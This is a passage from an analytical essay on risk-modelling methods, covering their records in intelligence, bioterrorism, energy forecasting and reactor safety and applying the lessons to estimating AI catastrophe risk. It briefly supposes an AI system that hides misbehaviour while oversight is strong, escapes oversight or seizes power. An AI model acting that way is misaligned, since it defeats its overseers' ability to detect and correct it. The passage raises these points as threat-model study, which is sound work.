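The Middle East project left a fuller record. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, explains how a panel of analysts estimated the chance of Arab-Israeli hostilities from autumn 1974 to June 1976. They considered four hypotheses about the next 30 days:

- Syria, Israel and Egypt were planning no major hostilities.
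- Syria was planning a major military action against Israel.
- Israel was planning to attack an Arab state.
- Egypt was planning to disavow its disengagement agreement with Israel.

For each round, the analysts submitted any news or intelligence they thought relevant. A coordinator sent everyone the combined list, and each analyst judged separately how likely each item would be under each hypothesis. Each analyst's probabilities were then updated using Bayes' rule.

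Schweitzer gives a simplified example in which an analyst starts with a 10% chance that Israel is planning an attack on Syria. Israel's finance minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks there is a 99% chance of such a statement if Israel is planning an attack and an 80% chance if it isn't. The new probability is

0.1 × 0.99 / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 12%.

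One such remark barely changes the probability, but ten equally weak items would raise it from 10% to 48%. That increase is correct only if the items are independent once we know whether Israel is planning an attack. Drawn as a Bayesian network, the method has an arrow from the hypothesis to every item and none between items. If ten officials are repeating the same talking point, the analyst should count it roughly once. Schweitzer's team asked analysts to rate only one of any overlapping items, but left each analyst to decide which items overlapped.

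Schweitzer claims as an advantage that the calculated probabilities moved away from 50% faster and further than the analysts' own overall judgements. Most of the analysts later agreed with the calculated probabilities. The difference may arise because people are too cautious in combining evidence, as Schweitzer believed, but counting the same evidence several times would also have produced it.

The panel was right that there would be no war. The analysts generally started with a 70% to 95% probability of no hostilities, and the evidence never supported the other hypotheses, none of which came true. Schweitzer acknowledges that the technique's predictive value is hard to judge until a war occurs during such an exercise.

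A long peaceful period is still some evidence. The project lasted about 20 months. If the chance of war had been a steady 30% a month, the probability of 20 peaceful months in a row would have been less than 0.1%. At 5% a month, it would have been 36%, and at 1%, 82%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a constant 30% forecast, but does little to distinguish 5% from 1%. Someone who predicted "no war" every month without reading any intelligence would have been right every time.

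The hypotheses were also difficult to score because they were about what governments were planning, and a government can plan an attack and then call it off. Schweitzer argues that a high probability that later fell wasn't necessarily wrong, since the war might have happened if other factors had coincided. That is reasonable for any single forecast, but the panel would need many forecasts to show that it was calibrated. The project ended when the analysts turned their attention to Lebanon's internal conflict, which none of the four hypotheses covered.

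Writing down every step made it easier to see where analysts disagreed and let another person repeat the arithmetic. The project didn't test whether a second panel would have chosen similar evidence and probabilities. When the early reports showed names on the trend lines, a few analysts chose probabilities to get the result they wanted. The team mostly solved this by removing the names and giving people a separate chart for their hunches.

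Readers liked the reports, though perhaps for reasons that had little to do with Bayes' rule. Schweitzer suggests that a clear graph and a short list of evidence might explain much of their success. Heuer found that analysts within the agency typically began sceptical or hostile but came to think the work worthwhile. He had hoped to change how other analysts worked, and describes his success as modest. Narrative essays remained the main form of political analysis.

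### Attackers who choose

The Middle East panel treated evidence as a by-product of a plan. But a government preparing a surprise attack will try to produce the evidence that people expect in peacetime. Adversaries can also respond to new defences by attacking where protection is weaker, and this became the central issue in the dispute over the US government's assessment of bioterrorism.

The Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. It covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree with branches for the terrorists' choices, such as which agent to use, and for what happened after an attack. Experts supplied the probabilities for the choices. The National Research Council reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and advised against using it for decisions until the department had corrected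 the faults.

The council's main objection was that the probability of each choice should depend on the country's defences, which terrorists can observe. In an invented example, agent A would kill 1,000 people and agent B would kill 800. Experts think an attacker would choose A 60% of the time. The government can afford either a vaccine that prevents 90% of the deaths from A, or detectors that prevent 30% of the deaths from both.

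| Policy | Expected deaths per attack, with fixed 60:40 odds | Deaths per attack, if the attacker picks the deadlier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 920 | 1,000 |
| Vaccine against A | 380 | 800 |
| Detectors | 644 | 700 |

If the odds are fixed, the vaccine is clearly the better investment. If the attacker knows about the vaccine and switches to B, the detectors are better. Both columns are coherent and any competent team could reproduce the arithmetic, so neither check would reveal that relying on the first column would lead to a bad decision.

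The second column also has weaknesses. It assumes that attackers want to kill as many people as possible, know about the vaccine and can make either agent. A group that has spent years learning to produce A may be unable to switch. The council recommended modelling the attackers' decisions explicitly, so that experts estimate the attackers' aims, knowledge and abilities instead of how often they will choose A. The experts may be just as unsure about these, but their assumptions are visible, and the model can show how the attackers' choice changes when the government buys a vaccine. An event tree can still calculate the consequences if the probabilities on the tree's first branches come from such a model.

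The AI story has a similar problem. In its network, the chance of a warning incident depends on the system's goals but not on oversight. A system that could recognise strong oversight might avoid causing incidents until oversight weakened. The absence of incidents would then be much less reassuring than the network implies, and the modeller would need to add an arrow from oversight to incidents.

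### Better reasoning and better forecasts

Official guides have often recommended these methods without evidence that they improve predictions. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Methodology Catalog* (1983), a guide for the agency's analysts, describes morphological analysis as a good way to organise a problem and stimulate ideas. It recommends the method for exploring possible threats, but warns against using it to predict when they will arrive or how large they will be.

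The catalogue's example concerns forces that might oppose a US intervention in the Persian Gulf. It lists five components of the threat, including divisions, tanks and aircraft, each with a low, best and high estimate. The estimates can combine in up to 243 ways, such as few divisions with heavy air support. An analyst who only reads down the low, best and high columns sees three of these combinations. The catalogue also remarks that people believe qualitative results less readily than quantitative ones. This may help explain the appeal of numbers, though it is a poor reason to prefer them.

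A more recent review of over 100 books and articles, fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, found good support for training human forecasters and for statistical prediction. It found little evidence that foresight methods work, which include developing scenarios to improve plans. The review attributes this partly to a lack of interest in testing them, so the methods may be better than their record shows. The Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing anonymous answers from the rest of the group, improves accuracy, but other ways of organising a group do about as well and most take less time.

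fp21 also describes an experiment in which forecasters who compared a problem with past cases in a structured way were right 46% of the time, against 32% for the others. Left to themselves, people avoided the technique because it was hard work. Schindler's respondents would have sympathised.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the analysis of competing hypotheses in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. Heuer developed this technique, and intelligence agencies have taught it widely. Analysts list several explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Analysts trained in the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent than those of untrained analysts.

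A purely statistical correction worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them coherent and averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. So repairing incoherence can improve accuracy, at least when combined with averaging. However, the correct answer followed from the information supplied, and the analysts didn't have to work out what was missing.

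The same distinction applies to the most encouraging experiments with Bayesian networks. A team led from Monash University in Australia developed the software BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) for a US intelligence research programme. Members of a small group first work separately on a network's variables, arrows and probabilities. They then discuss one another's work and revise their own. Finally, the group settles on one network and writes a report from it.

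In *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), Korb, Nyberg and colleagues randomly assigned 256 people to work either in teams using BARD or alone with ordinary office software. The study compared how 25 teams and 58 individuals did on three problems over five weeks. The problems tested whether people could calculate probabilities correctly and avoid tempting fallacies, such as overlooking that one cause can explain away another.

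The teams did far better on all three problems, with average scores above the individuals' average by 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores. If the individuals' scores followed a bell curve, an average team would have beaten about 92% of them on the problem with the smallest gap.

Some of that advantage must come from working in a group, since the individuals had nobody to catch their mistakes. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of the software. But in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people working alone with BARD's network-building tools beat a control group by 0.8 standard deviations. This is good evidence that building a network helps people reason from the information they are given.

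It isn't evidence that they would forecast a war or an AI catastrophe more accurately. The researchers wrote the problems and included the necessary facts and probabilities in the text, so they knew the answers. A group assessing the AI story would have to supply the 20% chance of harmful goals itself. If the true figure were 2%, the group could avoid every fallacy with BARD's help and still arrive at a risk ten times too high.

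## The record in energy planning

Energy planners have used the same methods as intelligence analysts, and energy has better public records, such as quarterly oil prices and the electricity output of each country's reactors. The planners produce forecasts and scenarios. A forecast gives a number or a probability for a particular date, so we can score it once that date arrives. Planners don't say how likely their scenarios are, so a single scenario can't be wrong, but we can ask whether a set of them allowed for what happened.

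### French nuclear planning in the 1970s

In the early 1970s, French government planners assumed that nuclear power stations would produce 900 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000. The actual figure was about 400. Duperrin and Godet (1973), in *Méthode de hiérarchisation des éléments d’un système*, a report for the French Atomic Energy Commission, listed this assumption among 51 factors that might shape the future of nuclear energy. They distrusted forecasts that extend past trends, and complained that "the magic of the number" made such forecasts look certain. As an example, they cited a forecast that French electricity use per head would triple between 1970 and 2000. That forecast was fairly accurate, as use per head rose to a little over two and a half times its 1970 level.

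Their alternative was structural analysis. A team from several disciplines filled in a table showing whether each factor promotes another (+1), hinders it (−1) or doesn't affect it (0). The analysts then ranked the factors twice, once by their number of direct links and once by the number of feedback loops they belong to, which they computed with a program called MICMAC. Suppose strikes affect three things that affect nothing else, while fuel prices and demand affect only each other. Strikes have the most direct links, but fuel prices and demand rank higher by loops. The table doesn't record how strong each influence is, so weak and strong influences count equally.

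A ranking like this doesn't predict what will happen or when. Godet nevertheless claimed later that the analysis had identified the importance of power station siting early. Siting did become a serious dispute: protesters fought a planned nuclear plant at Plogoff in Brittany, and President Mitterrand cancelled it in 1981. But Godet was judging a method he had helped invent, and he picked out siting after seeing which factors had caused trouble. With 51 factors to choose from, at least one of those near the top was bound to look like a successful prediction.

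A second study gives the claim little support. Duperrin, Godet and Puiseux (1975), in *Les scénarios du développement de l'énergie nucléaire à l'horizon 2000*, ranked 65 variables chosen with the help of about twenty engineers from the commission and the state electricity company. Limits on sites for power stations were on the list but not among the eleven variables that ranked highest by loops. Public awareness of the environment came first, which seems right in hindsight. But protest, which stopped Plogoff, fell from 8th place by direct links to 29th by loops. If the 1973 ranking did put siting near the top, two overlapping teams disagreed about it within two years, which would count against the method's repeatability.

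Duperrin and colleagues acknowledged that the rankings depended on the personal judgement of the engineers who filled in the table. Energy technologies such as solar power and hydrogen rose in the rankings when the program counted loops, while political variables mostly fell. The researchers wondered whether they had mapped the decision makers' thinking.

### Six events and one expert

The second half of the 1975 study can be scored. It asked 18 experts for the probabilities of six events in Western Europe by 2000, then applied SMIC, the program that looks for the coherent probabilities closest to an expert's answers. The study shows one expert's results in detail:

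| Event by 2000 | Expert's answer | After correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy use of at least 5 tonnes of coal equivalent per head a year | 30% | 30% | No: under 1 tonne |
| Income per head growing by more than 3.5% a year | 20% | 27% | No: about 2% |
| A single currency, a unified defence and a common government | 40% | 41% | No: seven of the nine member states shared a currency |
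| Growth takes second place to quality of life | 20% | 22% | No clear test |
| Laws that rule out new nuclear plants except underground or at sea | 70% | 54% | No |
| New energy sources supply at least 5% of energy | 50% | 42% | No: under 1% |

The expert's answers about the nuclear laws were badly incoherent. The expert gave such laws a 10% chance if Europe united, a 30% chance if it didn't, and a 70% chance overall, but the overall chance has to lie between the first two. The answers involving the other four events imply overall figures between 44% and 59%, so the program adjusted the figure to 54%. To do so, it raised the chance of the laws in a united Europe from 10% to 54%, which is too large a change to treat as a correction of what the expert meant. Duperrin and colleagues suspected that people often confuse causal relations with conditional ones.

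The correction improved the expert's forecast, lowering its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.16 on the five events with a clear outcome. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. None of the five events happened, so answering 10% to everything would have scored 0.01.

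The corrected figures also imply about a 13% chance that none of the six events would happen, which is roughly how things turned out. That is slightly higher than the 12% for "ecological France", the scenario with strict nuclear laws and successful new energy sources that Duperrin and colleagues call this expert's most probable. One expert, chosen to illustrate the method, can't show whether it works. But analysts looking for memorable scenarios may easily overlook a future in which nothing on the list happens.

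### Oil prices, forecast and actual

Bayesian networks, which the researchers called belief networks, have a clearer record. *ARCO1* (Abramson 2013, first published in 1991) describes a network of about 140 equations for forecasting the oil price. Abramson, a computer scientist, built it with planners at the Atlantic Richfield oil company. Economic variables such as growth and production capacity came largely from data. For politics, the planners rated relations between the Persian Gulf producers on a five-point scale from harmony to war, and their respect for production quotas on another from strict compliance to rampant cheating. The network converted these ratings into production above or below the natural level.

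The program ran the network 100 times for each quarter of 1990. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how widely the results spread. If the results follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average.

| Quarter | Forecast early in 1990 | Forecast in July | Forecast after the invasion of Kuwait | Actual average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
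| First | $20.87 (2.9) | – | – | $21.70 |
| Second | $20.62 (3.3) | – | – | $17.76 |
| Third | $21.23 (4.1) | $19.18 (2.5) | $25 | $26.31 |
| Fourth | $21.84 (4.4) | $20.79 (4.4) | $29–31 | $31.91 |

The first two forecasts were fairly good, with both prices less than one standard deviation from the average. Then Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and the fourth-quarter price was 2.3 standard deviations above the original forecast. The July update used more data but was worse for the third quarter. It gave a lower price and a narrower spread, and missed by almost three standard deviations.

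Over the four quarters, the network's original forecasts were off by $4.70 on average. Assuming that the price would stay at its late-1989 level of about $20 would have given an average error of $5.50. The network was only slightly more accurate than this simple assumption, and four quarters are too few to show that the advantage would last. Xu's *Forecasting oil prices* describes the task as difficult even a short time ahead and finds no consensus on which methods are more reliable.

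The political part of the network failed even though its scale included war, the event that upset the forecast. The planners had taken the Iran–Iraq war as their pattern and assumed that quarrels in the Gulf would lead to overproduction and low prices. They had not considered that consumers might boycott two producers. Moving the rating towards war would therefore have tended to push the forecast in the wrong direction. In the original forecast, ten of the 400 simulated quarters had prices between $31 and $40, so the model allowed for such a price but not for what caused it.

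After the invasion, the team redrew the network, assuming that the boycott would hold and that every other producer would pump as much as it could. Abramson calls the resulting forecasts remarkably accurate, and they were within about $1.30 of the actual prices. But the team made them in late August and early September, when most of the third quarter was over. The new assumptions also removed nearly all uncertainty, so the forecasts have no standard deviation, and both actual prices were higher than forecast. Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ Newsletter* (1991) mentions a spike to $40 a barrel in the fourth quarter, which the quarterly average does not show.

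Abramson presents the 1990 models as a demonstration of flexibility, not accuracy. Quick revision is a strength of the approach, but the September version would have been of little use to someone who had signed a supply contract in July. Abramson and Finizza (1995) later used Bayesian networks to forecast annual average prices.

### Ranges that were too narrow

Long-range energy studies usually offer a range of scenarios, but the outcome has often been at the edge of that range or outside it. In 2002, Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey reviewed forecasts of American energy use in 2000 and found that actual use was at the very bottom of the range forecast in the 1970s. The Tyndall Centre (2026), a British climate research group, reviewed more than 80 British energy scenarios from 2000 to 2009. Only one had explored a fall in energy demand like the one that followed.

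Projections for solar power missed in the other direction, with annual installations far exceeding the paths in the International Energy Agency's scenarios. Pielke, in *Hits and Misses*, asks whether policy, technology, economics or flawed scenarios explain such gaps. The agency's scenarios that start from a policy goal aren't forecasts, so missing them isn't an error in the ordinary sense. But investors and governments use them to judge what is possible, so it matters a good deal if every path is too low.

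Eighty scenarios are also much weaker evidence than eighty independent opinions. The Tyndall Centre points out that what counts as plausible depends on which institutions commission the scenarios, who writes them and which models they use. If everyone uses the same few models and assumes that a growing economy needs more energy, more scenarios will fill in the middle of the range without widening it.

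Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in 2008 that detailed storylines make this worse. They warned that each added detail makes a story seem more likely and other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine, so analysts choose ranges that are too narrow. The oil network fits this description fairly well, since a familiar story about quarrelling producers left out the possibility of a boycott.

Ross cites Richard Rosen's *Problems with creating useful scientifically valid futures scenarios* (2025) to support the view that a central path with a single range around it is often not enough for policy. Even a wide range doesn't show whether its upper edge comes from a temporary shock, a lasting change or uncertainty about how the system works. An oil importer would need a reserve for a price spike but different power stations for a lasting change.

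A newer approach checks scenarios before their target date. Asia Clean Energy Forum's *Short term Validation of Scenarios* (2026) presents a tool that compares climate scenarios with past observations, near-term technology outlooks and other models, then marks the results green, yellow or red. Only the comparison with observations tests the scenarios against real events, since the other two mostly measure agreement with other projections. The outlooks come partly from the International Energy Agency, which underestimated the growth of solar power, so a similar tool fifteen years ago would probably have marked red any scenario that was right about solar.

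### Testing the climate panel's storylines

In 2000 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a set of emissions scenarios built around four storylines, such as a world of rapid growth and global trade. It gave them no probabilities, so they could not be scored as forecasts. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) instead tested the storylines' internal consistency using cross-impact balances, in which experts score how strongly each condition promotes or hinders the others. Schweizer and Kriegler combined the same assumptions in a very large number of ways and ranked the published storylines among the results by consistency.

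The four storylines varied widely in consistency. The ranking also showed that one type of future, with highly carbon-intensive development, was underrepresented in the published set. Teams that write storylines one at a time cannot easily notice such a gap. This is probably the best result that any of the three methods has achieved in energy planning, because it identified a specific omission in an influential set of scenarios.

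The missing futures may still have been unlikely, because consistency here only means agreement with the experts' scores. If the experts believe that abundant coal leads to heavy coal use, a coal-heavy world will come out as consistent whether or not they are right. Pielke criticizes a later, widely used high-emissions scenario on these grounds in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*. He argues that it was implausible from the start because it relied on a flawed theory of coal expansion, a rapid switch from petroleum to liquid fuel made from coal, and a slowdown in solar technology.

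The two arguments are compatible, because a set of scenarios can have too few carbon-intensive futures of one kind and still include an implausible one of another kind. To tell the two kinds apart, an analyst needs evidence about coal and solar panels from outside the matrix. Scores from a second panel of experts would also help, by showing whether the ranking changes.

Consistency rules can also admit very few scenarios or none, according to a criticism by Salo and colleagues that Ross reports. If an analyst then loosens the rule until a convenient number of scenarios pass, the analyst is again choosing the range of futures by hand.

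### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) did the most to establish fault trees and event trees in energy, but it is also the best-known case of false precision. Jackson and colleagues credit it with showing that analysts could break a complex failure into observable events, give each a probability and combine the probabilities. The study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs. Its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites, a comparison critics found misleading.

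The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group praised the method but couldn't determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the margins of error were greatly understated, for reasons that included thin data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty from one step to the next. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

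Error margins can come out too narrow when related errors are treated as independent. Suppose an accident needs three failures, and each estimate might be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the three errors are unrelated, they will partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 3^√3, or 6.7. If the same optimistic engineers made all three estimates, the errors multiply, and the factor is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The central estimate is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from it which margin applies.

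The failures can also share a cause. In March 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to some cables. The fire disabled several safety systems at once. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have made this look almost impossible.

Two months after the commission's withdrawal, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. US commercial reactors had by then run for several hundred years in total. If the total was 500 years, the chance of at least one core melt by that date was about 2.5% at the study's rate and about 22% at a rate ten times higher. The accident is therefore evidence for the higher rate, by roughly nine to one, but a single accident can't establish which rate is right.

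The accident also supported the study's ranking of causes. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, while the study gave more weight to small leaks and human error. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. A regulator who used the study's ranking but not its probabilities would have focused on the right kinds of failure.

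Some nuclear risk estimates will never get such a test. A waste repository has to work for thousands of years, so nobody who approves one will learn whether the estimate was accurate. Salo and colleagues use this example for their method, which calculates the lowest and highest possible risk. Reporting that range instead of one figure at least shows that information is missing, provided that the experts' own limits are wide enough. The Lewis group's finding about error margins is a reason to doubt that experts usually set them wide enough.

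### Which lessons transfer to AI

The Reactor Safety Study used failure records for pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count, and its margins of error were still too narrow. Nobody has a comparable record of how often AI systems acquire harmful goals. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the study's method assumes analysts can identify most kinds of failure in advance, whereas AI systems can fail in ways that hide the errors in their output. Margins of error in a model of AI catastrophe should therefore be wider than those for a reactor.

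In the AI story, weak oversight, harmful goals and lost control had a 1.6% chance of occurring together. If each of the three estimates multiplied to get that figure could be half or double the true value, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.2% to 12.8%.

Reactors also stay much the same for decades, so lessons from one accident apply to other plants. The oil market was less stable. Abramson expected a finished network to need new numbers each year and new arrows only rarely, but the invasion forced the team to redraw the network within the year. AI changes faster than either. A model based on systems released in one year may have the wrong arrows for systems released two years later, so its makers should say in advance which developments would make them redraw it.

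For reactors, the ranking of causes was more useful than the probabilities, but this lesson applies only partly to AI. Reactor analysts could trace causes on the drawings of an actual plant. In the AI scenario, adding one plausible arrow, from the race to harmful goals, made preventing the race almost as effective as guaranteeing strong oversight. Because one arrow can change the ranking this much, analysts need evidence for it before anyone spends money based on the ranking.

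We can score the French questionnaire's event defined as 5 tonnes of coal equivalent per head a quarter of a century later, but not its event about growth taking second place to quality of life. AI modellers could define oversight and warning incidents as precisely as the first event. They could ask, for example, whether any of five named developers will release a system by the end of 2028 without review by an outside body with the power to stop it. We will know the answer long before we know whether people have lost control. A panel that does well on such questions would deserve some trust about oversight, but its record would not show whether it can predict what happens after a system with harmful goals escapes oversight.

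## Bias in the judgements that fill the models

All three methods depend on people's answers, which can be biased even when the questions are precisely worded. Analysts choose the variables, decide which ones affect each other, and then supply or collect the numbers. Mistakes in the choice of variables are the hardest to repair, because nobody estimates the probability of something that isn't in the model.

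### Missing variables

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three published in 1978 on whether people notice what a fault tree leaves out. College students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and divided them among the causes in a diagram. Some saw six causes and a heading for "all other problems", while the rest saw the same heading but only three of the causes. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all possibilities. Students who saw the shorter list should have given "all other problems" a larger share if they noticed that causes were missing.

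| Cause | Full diagram | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed | Battery, fuel and engine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | – |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | – |
| Ignition | 14% | – | 34% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | – |
| Mischief | 5% | – | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| Correct share for "all other problems" | – | 47% | 61% |

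Most of the missing share went to the causes the students could see. Mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Those who saw the first shortened diagram gave "all other problems" 22%, when the answers of mechanics who saw the full diagram implied 44%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students only 16%. But only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference could be chance.

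In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram thought the car was less likely to fail overall. So if a model of loss of control over AI lists harmful goals but not accidents, experts may attribute too much of the danger to harmful goals and also underestimate the total.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which heading a cause belongs under, or may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Asking experts to list causes before they see a diagram would help with the first problem, and clearer definitions would help with the second. Misplaced trust is harder to correct, and a polished diagram from an official body might make it worse.

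Analysts are also more likely to include dangers they have heard a lot about. Slovic and colleagues report other work in which people judged that accidents killed as many Americans as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Two newspapers had printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide.

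Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, cite a finding that 90% of the RAND Corporation's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, even though one was very unlikely. Planning for such an attack put missiles on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely. Montgomery and Nelson think the paperclip story has the same effect on AI planning, because it is so memorable that planners neglect more likely dangers, such as a system that deliberately seizes power.

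Their remedy is to change as little about the future as possible and avoid assuming major technological disruptions. This would keep out some far-fetched scenarios, but it's risky advice for a fast-moving technology. In 2020 it might well have excluded a scenario in which one AI system plays every member of a panel of energy experts, and researchers have since built such a system.

### Links that make a good story

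Adding a cause to a story makes its outcome easier to believe, even though every added condition makes the story less probable. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy and published a series of experiments on it in 1983. In one, 115 students read about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and chose whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. Only 29% made the same mistake when the second statement was that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated man, Mr G., was over 55. About half of the errors therefore seem to have come from the link between age and heart attacks.

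Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul about events in the following year. Many of the participants used scenarios in their work. One group judged how likely an outcome was, and another judged how likely the same outcome was together with a possible cause. The table also includes a question that Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students.

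| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

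Nobody in these groups contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. A program that checks each expert's answers for coherence would have found nothing wrong. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to bring out the error, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary work.

Bias may have affected a survey of AI researchers. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%. Others were asked a narrower question, about the probability of the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. Chance differences between the groups could explain this, but naming a cause could also have made the outcome seem more likely.

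The same habit can make people underestimate a risk. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people who judge by scenarios tend to overrate outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, and underrate outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A plan that needs seven independent steps, each 90% likely to work, fails more often than it succeeds. In a model of AI catastrophe, people may therefore overrate both a vivid chain of events that leads to disaster and a safety plan whose steps all look sound.

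### Numbers that depend on the question

Experts who agree on the variables and links can still give very different numbers if the analyst changes the wording of the questions. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers asked for the death rates of various illnesses in four ways, then converted every answer to deaths per 100,000 people affected.

| Question | Heart attacks | Strokes |
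|---|---|---|
| Of every 100,000 people affected, how many die? | 13,011 | 11,011 |
| This many people were affected. How many died? | 3,666 | 4,648 |
| For each person who died, how many survived? | 131 | 181 |
| This many people died. How many survived? | 27,477 | 24,758 |
| Actual rate | 16,250 | 11,765 |

The highest answer for heart attacks is about 200 times the lowest. An AI modeller might get a much lower risk estimate by asking how many similar systems would stay under control for each one that escapes than by asking for the chance of escape.

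People are also too sure of their numbers. When researchers ask for a range that has a 98% chance of containing the true value, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time. Seven internationally known engineers once predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. The Reactor Safety Study set its error margins with the same kind of procedure. In another experiment, a lecture on probability and calibration helped only a little. Afterwards, people were right on 83% of the answers they gave odds of at least 50 to 1, when they should have been right on at least 98%.

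Scenario exercises, which consultants often recommend as a cure for overconfidence, can distort experts' probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts imagine many ways in which Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but the total for Canada averaged 158% afterwards. The exercise also raised the probabilities experts gave to events that didn't happen. It affected open-minded specialists the most, although open-minded experts were generally the better forecasters.

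Dividing every answer by 1.58, so that a 50% chance becomes 32%, would correct the bias only if the exercise inflated every outcome in the same proportion. It probably inflated the most vivid outcomes more.

The effect doesn't require vivid stories. In another experiment, separate groups each estimated the percentage of couples with a particular number of children, from none to nine, and the groups' average answers added up to 199%. This and the fault-tree study suggest that people give more probability to the possibilities they are explicitly asked about. If one team divides loss of control into six routes and another into two, the first may well report a higher total risk even when both consult the same experts.

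### Whether dividing a question helps

All three methods divide a hard question into easier ones. Some applications of cross-impact analysis assume that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than overall ones, which Gordon admits is "unproved".

Some evidence suggests that dividing a judgement into parts protects people from being swayed by a story, though Tversky and Kahneman say only that it gives "some protection". They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. 65% of the students made the error of giving a higher second figure. When the researchers also asked for the percentage of men over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. Earlier studies had found that people's direct estimates for two events together tend to exceed the product of their own estimates for the parts.

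That evidence concerns coherence more than accuracy. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested accuracy in 1994 with 280 people and ten questions about quantities that the researchers could look up. Dividing a question into parts helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise, it often made the answers worse. In 1993, Max Henrion, who built the apple-tree network, and two colleagues tested whether division improved people's probability ranges and found no clear improvement. An AI catastrophe resembles the cases where division helped, because its probability is both uncertain and possibly extreme. But those questions were about quantities, and people knew something about the parts, whereas nobody has much experience of what happens after a system with harmful goals escapes oversight.

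Conditional questions are also hard because the expert has to imagine that everything earlier in the chain has already happened. In the example of a five-step cyberattack, the attacker was equally likely to have a weak AI system, with a 20% chance of success at each step, or a strong one, with an 80% chance. Before the attack begins, the fifth step has a 50% chance of success. After four successes, the attacker almost certainly has the strong system, so the chance rises to about 80%. An expert who answers 50% at every step will greatly underestimate the chance of the whole attack. The same could happen with Carlsmith's six premises if each surprising development should make the next one less surprising.

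Division also takes a lot of work. Gordon says that most cross-impact studies use between 10 and 40 events. Ten events need 90 conditional judgements, which would take an hour and a half at one minute each. Forty events need 1,560, which would take 26 hours. Gordon remarks that people are likely to fall asleep before the end, and the officers in the Navy trial found even six events tedious. Tired experts may fall back on zeros or copy earlier answers, and the software would not flag either as an error. This is a practical reason to settle the missing arrows first, since the AI story needed 25 numbers as a cross-impact matrix but only 14 as a Bayesian network.

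### What reduces the bias

The easiest remedy is to reword the questions. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men had had heart attacks, instead of what percentage, the share of respondents who gave a higher figure for men over 55 with heart attacks than for all men with heart attacks fell from 65% to 25%. It fell to 11% when they also asked how many of the men were over 55. An AI modeller could likewise ask experts to imagine 100 versions of the next ten years and estimate the number in which people lose control of an AI system, the number in which the system has harmful goals, and the number in which both happen.

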